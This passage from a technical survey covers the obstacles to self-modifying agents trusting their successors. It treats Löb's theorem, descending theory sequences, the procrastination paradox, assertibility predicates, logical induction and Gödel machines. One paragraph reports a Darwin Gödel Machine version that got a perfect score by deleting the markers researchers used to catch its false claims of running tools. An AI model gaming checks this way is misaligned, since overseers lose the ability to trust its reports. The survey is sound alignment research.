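1. Suppose D, so that some Tₖ is consistent. Tₖ includes PA and proves that Tₖ₊₁ is consistent, so it proves D. Therefore PA + D is consistent.
2. PA + D can carry out step 1, so it proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it is inconsistent, which means that PA proves ¬D.
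3. T₀ proves that T₁ is consistent, so it proves D. It also includes PA, so it proves ¬D. The same goes for every Tₙ.

Step 1 works only because PA can prove that every theory in the sequence vouches for the next. Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, presents a sequence, found with Paul Christiano, that keeps PA from proving this. Let ψ(n) mean "n does not encode a proof of 0 = 1 in ZFC", where ZFC is the usual set theory with the axiom of choice. Then let

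Tₙ = PA + (ψ(n) → Con(Tₙ₊₁)).

If ZFC is consistent, ψ(n) is true for every n, and PA proves each case by calculation. So each Tₙ proves Con(Tₙ₊₁). But PA cannot prove ψ(n) for all n at once, so it can't prove that every Tₙ proves Con(Tₙ₊₁).

To show that T₀ is consistent, Fallenstein first reasons in ZFC and supposes that ZFC is inconsistent. Then there is a smallest n for which ψ(n) is false. For that n, the added axiom is trivially true, so Tₙ proves the same theorems as PA. It follows that Tₙ₋₁ is equivalent to PA+1, Tₙ₋₂ to PA+2, and so on down to T₀, which is equivalent to PA+n. ZFC proves that all of these are consistent, so it proves that if T₀ is inconsistent, ZFC is consistent. Now suppose that T₀ is inconsistent. ZFC would prove this by checking the contradiction, and would then prove its own consistency, which it cannot do if it is consistent.

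The later theories are consistent too, since otherwise T₀ would prove something false about T₁, and so on down the sequence. Every added axiom is therefore true, so all the theories are sound. The theories also hardly weaken along the sequence. Proof theorists measure a theory's strength with an ordinal, as Gentzen did for PA with ε₀, and Fallenstein notes that all the Tₙ have the same ordinal from some point on.

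An agent that uses these theories can build successor agents forever, but only for a Π1 goal such as "do not destroy the world". Consistency is not enough for a Σ1 goal such as "someone eventually presses the button".

### Why the button never gets pressed

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's own sequence does more, because each theory proves that the next one is sound. The theories are consistent, but Fallenstein points out that they are unsound. An agent's behaviour shows why no such sequence can be sound.

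Suppose the goal is for someone to press a button eventually. Agent n reasons in Tₙ. It builds agent n+1 if Tₙ proves that doing so leads to a press, and otherwise it presses the button itself. The proof in Tₙ has two cases. If agent n+1 presses the button, the goal is achieved. If it builds agent n+2 instead, then Tₙ₊₁ has proved that this leads to a press, and Tₙ₊₁ is sound, so someone will press the button. Every agent therefore builds the next one and nobody ever presses the button, which means each theory has proved something false. This is known as the procrastination paradox.

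Logicians have found how much soundness is too much for each theory in an infinite sequence to prove about the next. A theory is 2-consistent if it proves no false Σ2 sentence, or equivalently if it stays consistent when we add any true Π2 sentence. Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, start from the fact that no program can list an infinite sequence of sufficiently strong 2-consistent theories in which each proves that the next is 2-consistent. The argument with D explains this too. PA may be unable to prove that every theory in the sequence proves the next one 2-consistent, but this claim is a true Π2 sentence, so adding it to T₀ keeps T₀ consistent and restores step 1.

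Antonio Montalbán and Vladimir Shavrukov each asked whether the result also covers sequences that a program could list only with the help of an oracle for the halting problem. Łełyk and Walsh study the question for every level of consistency and find that the answer depends on the level, the complexity of the sequence's definition, and how one represents the sequence. An agent that runs on a computer can use only a sequence that a program can list, so the original result is the relevant one.

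### One theory with a parameter

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also proposed *parametric polymorphism*, which lets every agent use the same theory. The name comes from programming, where a polymorphic function works for inputs of any type. Here, a proof has to work for any value of an unspecified number κ.

In one version, the theory PAκ adds to PA a constant κ and, for every formula φ, the axiom

κ > 0 → (□φ(κ) → φ(κ − 1)),

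where □ stands for provability in PAκ. So PAκ trusts its own theorems, but only after lowering κ by 1. Whatever standard number we choose for κ, the axioms are true. If κ is 0, they say nothing. If they are true for κ = 5, then so is every theorem φ(κ), which means that φ(5) is true, and this is what the axioms require for κ = 6.

An agent now acts at time t only if PAκ proves that the action keeps the world safe for κ steps from t. Suppose it is considering a successor that will act at time t + 1 under the same rule. The successor will take only actions that PAκ proves keep the world safe for κ steps from t + 1. By the new axiom, those actions do keep the world safe for κ − 1 steps from t + 1. If the world is also safe at time t, then it is safe for κ steps from t, so the first agent can approve its successor. The same reasoning works for every later agent, with no loss of strength. Since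 the proofs hold for every standard value of κ, the world stays safe forever.

This approach requires a goal that can be divided into steps. With the goal "the world is safe for κ steps", one step is lost when the successor agent takes over, and the agent that built it can supply that step. The goal "someone eventually presses the button" can't be divided this way.

### Reflection in a proof assistant

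In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) implement a reflection principle in HOL4, a proof assistant based on higher-order logic (HOL), in which variables can range over sets and functions as well as individual objects. Their program proves statements of the form "if φ is provable, then φ", assuming that a large cardinal exists. A large cardinal is an infinite size so great that ordinary set theory cannot prove one exists.

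Fallenstein and Kumar use the large cardinal to build a model of HOL inside HOL. HOL's rules preserve truth, so anything HOL proves is true in this model. They then show that φ means the same inside the model as outside, and conclude that φ holds. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that Kumar had already built a model of HOL from a model of set theory, and that the new work derives the model of set theory from a simpler axiom.

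Löb's theorem doesn't block this, because "provable" here means provable in HOL without the large cardinal. The approving agent is one level stronger than the agent it approves of, just as R₅ is stronger than R₄. With an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals, the principle extends to *model polymorphism*, a technique meant for verifying systems that replace themselves. The approach works in practice, but it requires much stronger assumptions than PA.

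### Weaver's assertibility predicate

Weaver adds a new predicate that is not defined in terms of formal proofs. Write ■φ for "φ is assertible", meaning that a perfect rational justification for φ exists. Its main axioms are these:

- φ → ■φ (capture)
- ■(φ → ψ) → (■φ → ■ψ)
- ■∀n φ(n) ↔ ∀n ■φ(n)

He leaves out ■φ → φ and does not assume that every sentence containing ■ is true or false. This avoids the liar paradox. Let L be equivalent to ¬■L. If L holds, then ■L also holds by capture, which contradicts L, so the theory proves ¬L. If the theory also had ■L → L, it could derive ¬■L from ¬L. But ¬■L is equivalent to L, so the theory would be inconsistent.

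Let S be PA or a stronger theory in the language of arithmetic. Let S■ be S together with the axioms for ■, induction for formulas that contain ■, and an axiom stating that all the preceding axioms are assertible. S■ proves, by induction on the length of a proof, that all its theorems are assertible. It also proves that its own consistency is assertible. Löb's theorem does not apply, because S■ infers ■φ, rather than φ, from the provability of φ.

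Weaver then adds a "box rule" for agents, under which ■φ permits any action that φ permits. This handles all four cases in the table. From φ ∨ □φ, for example, the agent derives ■φ ∨ ■φ, which is equivalent to ■φ and so permits the same action as φ.

The box rule is safe if S is sound, since S■ then never proves ■φ for a false sentence of arithmetic. If S is only consistent, the rule can fail. When S is PA + ¬Con(PA), S■ proves ■(0 = 1), so the agent may do anything. S■ can't rule this out, because it never proves that any sentence is *not* assertible. Weaver notes that any model of S becomes a model of S■ if we let every sentence be assertible. The agent's trust comes from the box rule, which the designer has to supply from outside.

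To let agents delegate decisions, Weaver introduces constants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on, with the axiom κᵢ = κᵢ₊₁ + 1 for each i. These constants can't all be standard numbers, because standard numbers can't decrease forever. Agent i acts only if it proves that acting makes the goal assertible to degree κᵢ, meaning with κᵢ copies of ■ in front of it. If agent 1 activates agent 2, agent 2 will act only after proving that its action makes the goal assertible to degree κ₂. That theorem is assertible, which adds one more ■ and gives degree κ₁, so agent 1 may activate agent 2. All the agents use the same theory, and the chain never ends. But nothing in the derivation requires any agent to do more than activate the next one, as in the button example. Weaver calls the system "admittedly nonstandard" and thinks the problem, as currently posed, probably has no standard solution.

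### Probabilities that refer to themselves

An agent might settle for believing that its successor agent is very probably right. Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2013), in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, gave a language a symbol P for the probabilities that the agent assigns to the language's own sentences. They proved that the agent can assign these probabilities consistently and satisfy the following principle, for all rational numbers a and b:

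If a < P(φ) < b, then the agent gives probability 1 to the sentence "a < P(φ) < b".

The agent therefore knows its own probabilities to any finite precision, but not exactly. Let H be a sentence equivalent to "P(H) < ½". If P(H) were below ½, the agent would be certain of that and so of H, making P(H) equal to 1. If P(H) were above ½, the agent would be certain that H is false, making P(H) equal to 0. So P(H) is exactly ½, and the agent cannot tell whether P(H) is below ½.

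Knowing one's own beliefs in this way is different from trusting them. Suppose the agent learns that P(H) is at least ½. Then H is false by definition, so the agent should give H probability 0, even though it had judged the probability to be at least ½. The proof also shows only that such probabilities exist, and no program can compute them.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant and colleagues, 2016) provides an algorithm for assigning probabilities to mathematical sentences, although it is far too slow to use. The algorithm treats each probability as the price of a bet on a sentence. Each day it sets prices so that no trader with an efficient strategy and a limited budget can make unlimited profits. If the prices ignored some simple pattern in what PA proves, a trader could exploit that pattern.

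The resulting agent, called a logical inductor, trusts its future self. Roughly, if it supposes that its future probability for φ will be above p, it now gives φ a probability of at least about p. The definition uses a gradual threshold, where a future probability of p or less has weight 0, one of p + δ or more has weight 1, and the weight rises linearly in between. This prevents a sentence like H, which depends on a sharp cut-off, from undermining this trust.

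A logical inductor also comes to expect that PA has no proof of a contradiction within any length a program can specify, even if that length grows very fast. It never becomes certain of Con(PA), but the probability it assigns to Con(PA) does not go to 0 either. So it has something close to mathematicians' confidence in PA, which a proof-based agent in PA cannot have.

The guarantees hold only in the long run and don't limit the errors on any particular day. They also concern sentences that proofs can eventually settle. An agent deciding whether to build B needs to know what would happen if it did, but if it never builds B, nothing corrects its estimate. This is the problem of the five- and ten-dollar bills again. *Tiling agents* lists a 2018 post on the subject, *Logical Inductor Tiling and Why it's Hard*.

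*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) considers a different kind of reasoner, which estimates quantities from heuristic arguments that later arguments can overturn. If it trusted itself, it would raise its estimate of a quantity on learning that an argument for a larger value exists, even without seeing the argument. Löb's theorem doesn't seem to rule this out. But nobody has built such an estimator yet, and the paper says that investigating the question properly requires a clearer idea of how it would work.

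### Logics of knowledge and belief

Philosophers and economists often describe rational agents with logics in which Kφ means "the agent knows φ" and Bφ means "the agent believes φ". Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, observes that the standard ones satisfy counterparts of D1, D2 and D3. D3 becomes *positive introspection*, the principle that an agent who knows something knows that it knows it. If the agent can also consider self-referential sentences, Löb's theorem follows. These logics also have Kφ → φ as an axiom, so by Löb's theorem the agent knows every sentence, including false ones. Similarly, in logics that require an agent's beliefs to be consistent, the agent believes every sentence.

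Ahrenbach gives up positive introspection and keeps three principles: knowledge is true, knowledge implies belief, and beliefs are consistent. He adds "reasonable belief", the principle that if an agent believes φ, it does not also believe that it fails to know φ. A weaker version requires only that the agent does not *know* that it fails to know φ. Löb's theorem is not derivable in either logic.

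However, dropping positive introspection does not fix his account of knowledge. He argues that a realistic agent must be able to consider self-referential sentences, such as a sentence M that is equivalent to ¬KM.

1. KM → M is an axiom, and M implies ¬KM. So KM implies its own negation, and the logic proves ¬KM.
2. M is equivalent to ¬KM, so the logic proves M.
3. His rules say that the agent knows every theorem, so the logic also proves KM, which contradicts step 1.

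The logician Richard Montague published this argument in 1963, and it uses neither D2 nor D3. Ahrenbach's proof that his logic has models covers only the listed axioms, not sentences such as M. Consistent belief is still possible, as Feferman's provability predicate shows.

A proof-based agent could not use the idea anyway, because its designer cannot drop D3 while keeping the axioms. The agent's conclusions are the theorems its program derives, and D3 holds for those in any theory with a little induction.

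### Is proof too much to ask?

People often respond that the obstacle comes from demanding proof. Engineers rarely prove that a new design is better than the old one, and an agent that is 99.9% confident in T can act on that confidence without a proof.

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, proposed in 2003, is the classic design that requires proof. It starts with a program for its ordinary task and a proof searcher. The searcher's axioms describe the hardware, the environment, the goal and the machine's own initial code. The machine may rewrite any part of itself, including the searcher, once it proves that rewriting now is better than continuing to search. If the axioms are true, every rewrite improves the machine by its own measure.

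Some rewrites need no self-trust. For instance, the machine can prove that a faster sorting routine gives the same outputs as the old one. But if the new code will later rewrite itself based on new proofs, the machine has to judge rewrites it has not seen, and for that it needs line 3 of the table.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues described in 2025, replaces proofs with tests. It is a coding agent that edits its own program but not the language model it uses. It tests each new version on programming problems and keeps an archive of versions to branch from. Its score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a second benchmark.

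A system can pass a test without doing what the test is meant to measure. In one experiment, the researchers asked the system to stop falsely claiming that it had run tools. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers the researchers used to detect false claims. A Gödel machine with true axioms could not make this change if its goal were to stop making false claims, but it could if its goal were a high score.

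If an agent has an independent one-in-a-million chance of corrupting its goal each time it modifies itself, the goal has only about a 37% chance of surviving a million modifications. This is the best reason to want proofs when an agent will modify itself many times without supervision. But a proof is only as reliable as its axioms about the world, so proofs do not eliminate the risk.

Critics of the work on tiling have also suggested that an agent refuse any change that comes without a proof of safety, and accept the loss of a few good changes. But the obstacle arises for agents that follow this very rule. Such an agent rejects every successor that makes its own decisions with the same theory, not just the occasional safe change that lacks a proof.

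Another option is to limit what the agent may change. Weaver suggests letting the second agent think but not act, which for a self-modifying machine could mean forbidding it to rewrite certain parts of its code. A fixed component would then decide which changes to accept, and the agent could still improve the rest of its code. The designer has to trust this component, but the agent never has to approve a replacement for it.

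Self-modification can also go wrong for reasons unrelated to proof. Everitt (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, studies agents that choose whatever they value most. The option to modify themselves is harmless to such agents exactly when they anticipate the effects of a modification and judge those effects by their current goals. An agent that judged the future by its future goals could give itself a goal that is trivial to satisfy. The result concerns what an agent should value and doesn't explain how it could judge a successor whose reasoning it can't follow.

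### Recent work on tiling

Abram Demski, who also described the Troll Bridge problem, has returned to tiling in a more general form. He asks when one agent will choose to modify another, usually a version of itself at a different time. A set of properties tiles if, when both agents have them, the first agent will not choose a modification that removes them. This definition does not depend on proofs, so it also applies to agents that use probabilities.

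Such an agent compares the expected utility of leaving its future self alone with that of changing it. If it is sure that its future self will choose the best action available at the time, it expects to gain nothing by interfering. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* examines what happens to a 2025 tiling theorem when the agent is only approximately sure. The theorem's proof uses the agent's trust in its future choices only once, and the steps around it are exact equalities, so the error does not grow. If the agent trusts its future choices to be within ε of the best, it expects to gain at most ε from any self-modification.

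An agent could still modify itself for a gain smaller than ε, so to rule out modification altogether, ε has to shrink to zero as the agent learns. It also has to shrink uniformly across everything the agent might observe, because the agent's later observations depend on which modification it makes.
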